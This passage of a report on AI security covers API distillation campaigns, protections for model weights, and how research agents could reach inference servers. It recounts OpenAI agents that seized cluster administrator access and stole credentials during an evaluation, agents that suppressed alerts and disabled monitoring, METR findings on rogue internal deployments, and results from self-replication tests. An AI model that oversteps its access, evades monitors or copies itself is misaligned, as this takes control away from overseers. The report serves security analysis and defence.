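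| Alibaba | September | May–July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | September | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, judging training data |
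| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions, judging answers |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to two US senators. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic reported in the letter 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps the one in the table, so the two totals can't be added.

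The number of exchanges also overstates the number of training examples. Zhipu sent over three million requests in ten days, most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot's traffic included requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded these requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of the requests contained working passwords and other confidential data.

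A single request for a careful data analysis looks ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Anthropic identified the companies by comparing IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

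Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, because Anthropic holds the logs. The company also has a policy interest, since it supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes those limits more necessary.

The US government made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Parts of the advisory are careless, however. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until August of that year. The agencies also allege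 that Moonshot used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed to Chinese labs targeted its Opus models.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the US advisory, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

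China's Commerce Ministry responded by calling the US claims groundless and accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but objects to the fake accounts, the stolen cards and keys, and the use of its answers without permission. The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address those objections.

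### What the defences cost

Limiting how many requests each account can send wouldn't stop these campaigns, because they spread their traffic across too many accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter average about 26 per account per day. On the peak day in the September figures, nearly three million exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 each. Some accounts must have sent far more than the average, but a developer with a busy coding agent can also send hundreds of requests in a single turn. To hold 25,000 accounts to one million exchanges over the same 45 days, Anthropic would have had to allow each account less than one request a day.

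A provider therefore has to recognise groups of accounts, which requires comparing requests across customers. Carlini and colleagues warned that pooling users' queries in this way creates serious privacy risks. Pooling queries also conflicts with zero data retention.

Account checks have similar limits. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that gives people in China access to American models. Its suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents. If a provider requires a live face check, middlemen recruit people in low-income countries to pass it. Customers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and some pay 70 to 90% less than the official price.

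A distiller may not need an account, because the relays in this market record their customers' exchanges and sell them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it had bought. Uren expects the market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. He thinks the export controls that the US briefly imposed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models probably would have stopped distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models.

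Identity checks also burden honest customers, who have to hand over documents and may lose access if they can't. Anthropic limits this by requiring verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

Withholding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful to an imitator, because a model learns more from training on worked steps than on final answers. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, with an encrypted reference in place of the full text. Even so, Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered some of the hidden reasoning because the API did not tie it firmly enough to the session that produced it. Anthropic is strengthening that link. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier messages, instructions or tools on which the reasoning depends. Harnesses that edit their own history to save space may therefore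 need to change. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to monitor their own agents.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the answers are less useful for training. This is the riskiest of the defences for an innocent customer whom the provider suspects by mistake. Carlini and colleagues noted that adding noise to a model's scores could make the model less useful. A person reading slightly worse prose might notice, but a coding agent will save and run subtly worse code, and its owner has no way to find out that the provider changed it on purpose.

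Some defences have an effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. But its staff then moved to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

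### How much an imitation learns

The evidence supports the claim that distillation transfers useful skill, but it doesn't establish how much. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. In September, Anthropic added that its own experiments had produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent skills from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gave no scores. Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic found that a distilled student can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

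If that is right, a provider can't keep dangerous abilities from an imitator just by refusing dangerous questions. The claim comes from an interested party, but it is plausible because training on good reasoning in one field often helps in others.

The accused companies' behaviour is some evidence that the copied answers were valuable. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which it probably would not have done if the older model's answers had been just as good. But because access is cheap, even a modest gain can justify a large campaign, so the size of a campaign is not a measure of how much the company benefited.

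Benchmark results don't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude either. The German broadcaster DW reported that K3 rivals Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, but Moonshot also did its own training and research. Measuring Claude's contribution would require training the same student model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and comparing the results. Only Moonshot has the data to do this for K3.

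Separating the harness from the inference server does not prevent any of these campaigns. It keeps customers from reaching the model's weights, but they can still buy its answers through the API and train another model to imitate its behaviour. If the owner catches an imitator, it can cut off access, and the imitator then needs another source to copy the next model. But the owner can't take back the answers already sold or switch off a model trained on them.

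## Agents with the weights close at hand

A company that wants to copy a model through its API has to send millions of requests, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. Some agents are much closer to the weights. An agent may run on the same desktop computer as an open-weight model, or it may work inside an AI company, where its experiments need the company's own models and the code it writes can end up on the inference servers.

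### A model on the user's own computer

When a developer runs a downloaded open-weight model on the same computer as the harness and the agent's commands, theft of the weights hardly matters, because a thief could download them from the publisher. If the developer has trained the model further on private data, though, the weights may be worth stealing and may reveal some of that data.

The developer also loses the provider's protection, because no outside company checks the requests for misuse or can refuse them. Stopping the agent means ending the program or switching off the computer, and the agent's commands can restart the program if they have enough permissions. But the developer can read everything the model computes, including the full reasoning and activations that a customer of a commercial API never receives. This access helps only if the developer sets up a monitor to read that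 data.

Public weights still need protection against tampering. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing a single critical weight badly damaged a model's output. That damage would be obvious, but an attacker could do more harm by replacing the file with a version trained to write insecure code in certain situations. If the agent runs on the same computer that stores the weights, its commands might be able to replace the file, so a prompt injection lasting a few minutes could affect every later session.

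The inference engine's cache of intermediate results is also sensitive. Someone who can read it may be able to reconstruct the system prompt, and someone who can change it can steer the model while the logged prompt still looks harmless.

The developer can prevent much of this without buying a second computer. They can run the inference engine under its own user account, store the weights in a file that the agent's account cannot change, and run the agent's commands in a sandbox with no access to the engine or the weights file. Before loading the model, the engine can compare the file's fingerprint with the one the publisher lists. These protections fail if the agent has administrator rights, because it can then change the accounts, the file and the program that checks the fingerprint.

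### Separate compartments on one device

User accounts also depend on the operating system, which is a problem when the weights are secret and the computer belongs to someone else. AgenTEE is meant for this case and puts the harness, the model and outside applications in separate protected virtual machines. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that these parts come from companies that trust neither one another nor the operating system on the user's device. A travel app, for example, may hold credentials that the harness's developer shouldn't be able to read.

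Each virtual machine starts from a public software image that contains no secrets. Its owner verifies the virtual machine, then adds the weights, instructions or code. The virtual machines then verify one another and exchange messages through shared memory that the operating system can't read. An ordinary app on the device passes the user's requests to the harness but can't look inside it.

The design reduces how much software the companies have to trust. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, has about 300,000 lines of code and normally has full access to the machines' memory. In AgenTEE, the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but a component of about 27,000 lines controls what the hypervisor can do to the protected machines.

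Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a trip planner with two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared AgenTEE with ordinary processes and ordinary virtual machines. The times below are medians over nine queries, in seconds.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Slowdown from processes to AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | 5.1% |
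| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | 4.9% |

The researchers report 4.08% for the last row, but their own times give 4.9%, which is still below their claimed maximum of 5.15%. In three of the four rows, using virtual machines causes more than half of the slowdown, and the extra protection causes the rest.

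The absolute times are far too long for practical use, with a chatbot's answer from the larger model taking nearly five minutes. The protected machines on the small prototype couldn't yet use an accelerator, and the researchers expect much shorter times on a modern phone. The percentages may also change, because if an accelerator cut the computing time to a second, any fixed time spent passing messages between compartments would be a larger share of the total.

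AgenTEE protects companies' property better than it protects the user. It assumes that users trust their own operating system, which handles each request before the harness receives it, so malware in the operating system could change the request. Like the AEGIS router, AgenTEE also delivers any command a misled model outputs, such as a payment through the banking app.

### Why research agents need more access

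An AI company could keep its internal agents well away from the models, but then the agents couldn't do much AI research. An agent that tests a new training method needs accelerators. One that compares thousands of prompts has to call a model thousands of times, and one that studies activations or continues a model's training needs the weights. Redwood Research expects that some research will probably require weights on the machine where the agent's code runs.

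| What the agent's code can use | Work this allows | What a misbehaving agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, through a job queue | Training small models, testing code | Hide unauthorised work among its jobs |
| The internal inference API | Comparing prompts, generating and grading data | Run a harness of its own, but with every request passing through the company's service |
| A copy of the weights | Studying activations, further training | Run or retrain the model unmonitored, and copy it wherever the network allows |

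Redwood Research suspects that agents will often submit heavy jobs to a shared queue instead of having their own accelerators. As agents take over more of the labour, chips become the scarce resource, and a queue keeps the chips in use. It also lets the company record each job and check it before it runs.

One danger is what Redwood Research calls a "rogue internal deployment", in which a model starts an unauthorised agent without the company's intended safety measures. In the simplest version, an agent writes its own loop on its execution machine and runs a model on that machine's chips. The new agent's tool calls and model requests bypass the company's harness and inference service, so monitors in either place receive no data from it.

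If the agent doesn't have the weights, its unauthorised loop has to call the shared service. Redwood Research thinks basic monitoring there should catch blatant cases. Subtler ones would be harder to catch, because an approved experiment on agents also calls a model in a loop. But the service would still log the requests, and the company could refuse further ones as soon as it understood their purpose.

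A company can also limit what it stands to lose by giving the agent the weights of a smaller or older model, since many experiments don't need the newest one.

### From a code change to an inference server

An agent with no weights and no network connection to the inference servers may still be able to affect them, because those servers run software that somebody has to write. If agents write some of it, a change can cross the boundary as follows:

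1. The agent edits the inference software in its sandbox and submits the change.
2. Automated tests run, and a reviewer approves the change.
3. A build system combines the approved code into a release.
4. A deployment system installs the release on the inference servers.
5. The new code runs with the servers' permissions, which include reading the weights.

The sandbox never contacts an inference server in this sequence, so a firewall between them makes no difference. Redwood Research thinks that once AI does most of a company's work, changing the code or infrastructure is probably the best way for a model to steal its own weights without an employee's help. Blocking the inference servers' outgoing connections wouldn't prevent this on its own, because the new code could still send the weights out through the harness's server.

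Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself. The figure covers all merged code, so it doesn't show how much of the inference software Claude writes, and people may still make most of the important decisions. But a company that merges this much agent-written code can't treat a harmful change from an agent as a remote possibility.

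The usual reply is that someone reviews every change. How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a reviewer catches something. Suppose reviewers catch each harmful change with probability $d$, independently of the others, and treat what they catch as ordinary mistakes. An agent that submits $n$ harmful changes gets at least one through with probability

$$1 - d^n$$

With $d = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, that chance is 63%. If the company instead suspends the agent at the first harmful change it catches, the agent's first attempt has to succeed, and the chance falls to 1%. But a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake, and a company can't suspend its agents over every bug.

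People also can't read code as fast as agents write it. A company can ask another copy of the same model to review the changes, but the copy may miss the same problems, and a misaligned model might knowingly approve harmful ones. For tool calls, Redwood Research suggests asking a weaker but more trusted model whether an action is safe and sending doubtful cases to a person. The same approach could work for code. Human reviewers could then concentrate on software that runs on machines with weights, which is probably a small part of the code a company merges.

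Signed releases protect the later steps. After approval, the build system signs a fingerprint of the release with a secret key, and the inference servers install only releases with a valid signature. This prevents an agent from skipping the review or replacing the release on its way to the servers. But the signature doesn't show that the approved code is harmless, and it doesn't protect against an agent that can access the key.

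OpenAI's agents attacked a distribution system of this kind in July 2026, though not one known to supply inference servers. OpenAI reports that, beginning on 9 July, a research model replaced a container image (a program packaged with the files it needs to run) in Artifactory's cache. The replacement kept the name of a trusted image, so any machine requesting that image could have received the agent's version. The agent was trying to get its version to run on the target it had to break into for an evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it. If the machines fetching images had checked a signed fingerprint, they would have rejected the replacement despite its trusted name.

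### Administrator access at OpenAI

The agents went much further on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. They gained full control of a machine that ran Artifactory and moved from there into other systems. They became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which Kubernetes starts and manages containers. An administrator can normally run programs on any machine in the cluster and read the secrets stored in it.

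OpenAI also says the agents obtained three kinds of access tokens: for the service that stores secrets, the service that manages identities and permissions, and the platform that builds and tests software for the sandbox environment. The agents used these credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account, which may have exposed a limited part of the sandbox infrastructure to internet traffic.

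Most of this happened after OpenAI's security tool had raised its first alert, at 12:03 UTC.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read the contents of the secrets service |
| 3 h 56 min | Agents control the machine underneath an Artifactory container |
| 4 h 32 min | Agents start a container with high privileges in the cluster |
| 4 h 57 min | An agent replaces connection points that other agents are using in the evaluation |
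| 5 h 31 min | An agent solves the kind of challenge that the evaluation was meant to test |
| 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the agents could have read any weights. Its report doesn't specify whether machines in the cluster held any, or whether the stolen tokens gave access to inference systems or to OpenAI's model storage. OpenAI does state that the activity did not affect customer data or the function and availability of its products, which suggests that the public inference service kept running normally. That doesn't show whether the agents could have read weights, because an intruder can copy a file without interrupting anything.

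In response, OpenAI locked down the weights of the research model's family, moved the stored versions to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing their encryption keys. So copies of the weights had been in the research environment. OpenAI may have replaced the keys because it feared agents had seen them, or simply to make sure that nobody could run a model that had behaved so badly.

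There is also no sign that the agents were looking for weights. Where OpenAI explains their behavior, it says they were trying to complete an evaluation task. That is reassuring about these agents, but it means the incident didn't test whether OpenAI's permissions would have stopped an agent that tried to get the weights.

Outsiders have not publicly checked this part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

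More information may emerge from the lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the company's testing environment "flawed and exploitable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical internal systems, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

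### OpenAI's new research environment

OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. It monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. In August it had announced decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and closer monitoring of identity systems and cluster-management software.

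An offline cluster still needs some shared services. OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and then had teams of its own agents attack the environment. The agents found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

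One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Its developers had fixed the error in the source code in February but hadn't released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that had installed every available update would still have been vulnerable.

OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws its agents found, and it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. The exercise was a much better test than the one-off repairs in early July because the attackers were agents like those that had escaped. But they succeeded against nearly every service, so other flaws probably remain.

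On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that a pilot review had found earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. California's complaint also cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

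### Unauthorised agents at four companies

Other companies have such weaknesses too. METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, examined what new models could do inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta without being caught or stopped. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power.

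David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defences from the inside, found that models there had broad permissions, some cloud jobs ran outside the company's monitoring, and the monitors were trivial to trick. Adding another machine between the harness and the inference server would fix none of these problems. An agent that can start an unmonitored cloud job already has a place to run a second harness.

Rein also found frontier models comically bad at key parts of the process. Starting an unauthorised agent is easier than keeping it running while a company looks for it, and METR's term "minimal" covers only starting one. Rein's finding also predates the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack had far more freedom to act than an ordinary coding assistant, but anyone who relied on the models' clumsiness in May could not have done so safely for long.

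### Can a model copy itself?

An unauthorised agent on a company's machines still depends on that company's chips. To survive a shutdown, it would need a copy of a model on hardware that the company doesn't control. The chance of this is roughly

$$P = P_{\text{weights}} \times P_{\text{hardware}} \times P_{\text{running}} \times P_{\text{lasting}}$$

An agent's chance of success is the product of its chances of obtaining the weights, finding hardware, getting the model to run there and keeping it running, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the last three chances are 80% each, an agent that already has the weights succeeds 51% of the time, while one with a 1% chance of obtaining them succeeds about 0.5% of the time. Test results therefore mean little unless we know what the testers assumed about the agent's access to the weights.

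Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested agents that already had access to the files of the open-weight models they ran on. An agent based on Llama 3.1 70B created a separate running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one based on Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. Copying was therefore already feasible in 2024 for a model on the user's own computer, even with models that are weak by 2026 standards.

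The UK's AI Security Institute tested the steps of self-replication separately in *RepliBench* (2025), whose 20 families of tasks include buying computing power, stealing weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, or in nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. Models could steal weights from simple set-ups, but they struggled with identity checks and with building copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023.

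These results are also old, and newer models would probably do better. The agents of July 2026 completed several of the steps against real targets, including taking over other people's machines and keeping programs running on them. Neither the tests nor the July incident showed whether an agent could steal weights from a well-guarded inference server. Even without stealing weights, a runaway agent could switch to an open-weight model, so protecting a company's weights limits which model the agent can use more than whether it can run at all.

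### Many machines, one administrator

The number of machines is a poor guide to how easily an agent could reach the weights. AgenTEE prevents the harness from accessing the model's memory even though both are on a single device, while an agent that became administrator of OpenAI's cluster could act on every machine in it. If one of those machines had been an inference server, its separate hardware would have done little to stop the agent.

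Separate machines make permissions easier to enforce, but a shared administrator account or a build system that installs an agent's code on both sides can undo that advantage. To find out whether its research agents can reach the weights, a company has to trace every credential the agents could obtain, including those held by the services they use, and identify who can approve the code that runs on the inference servers.
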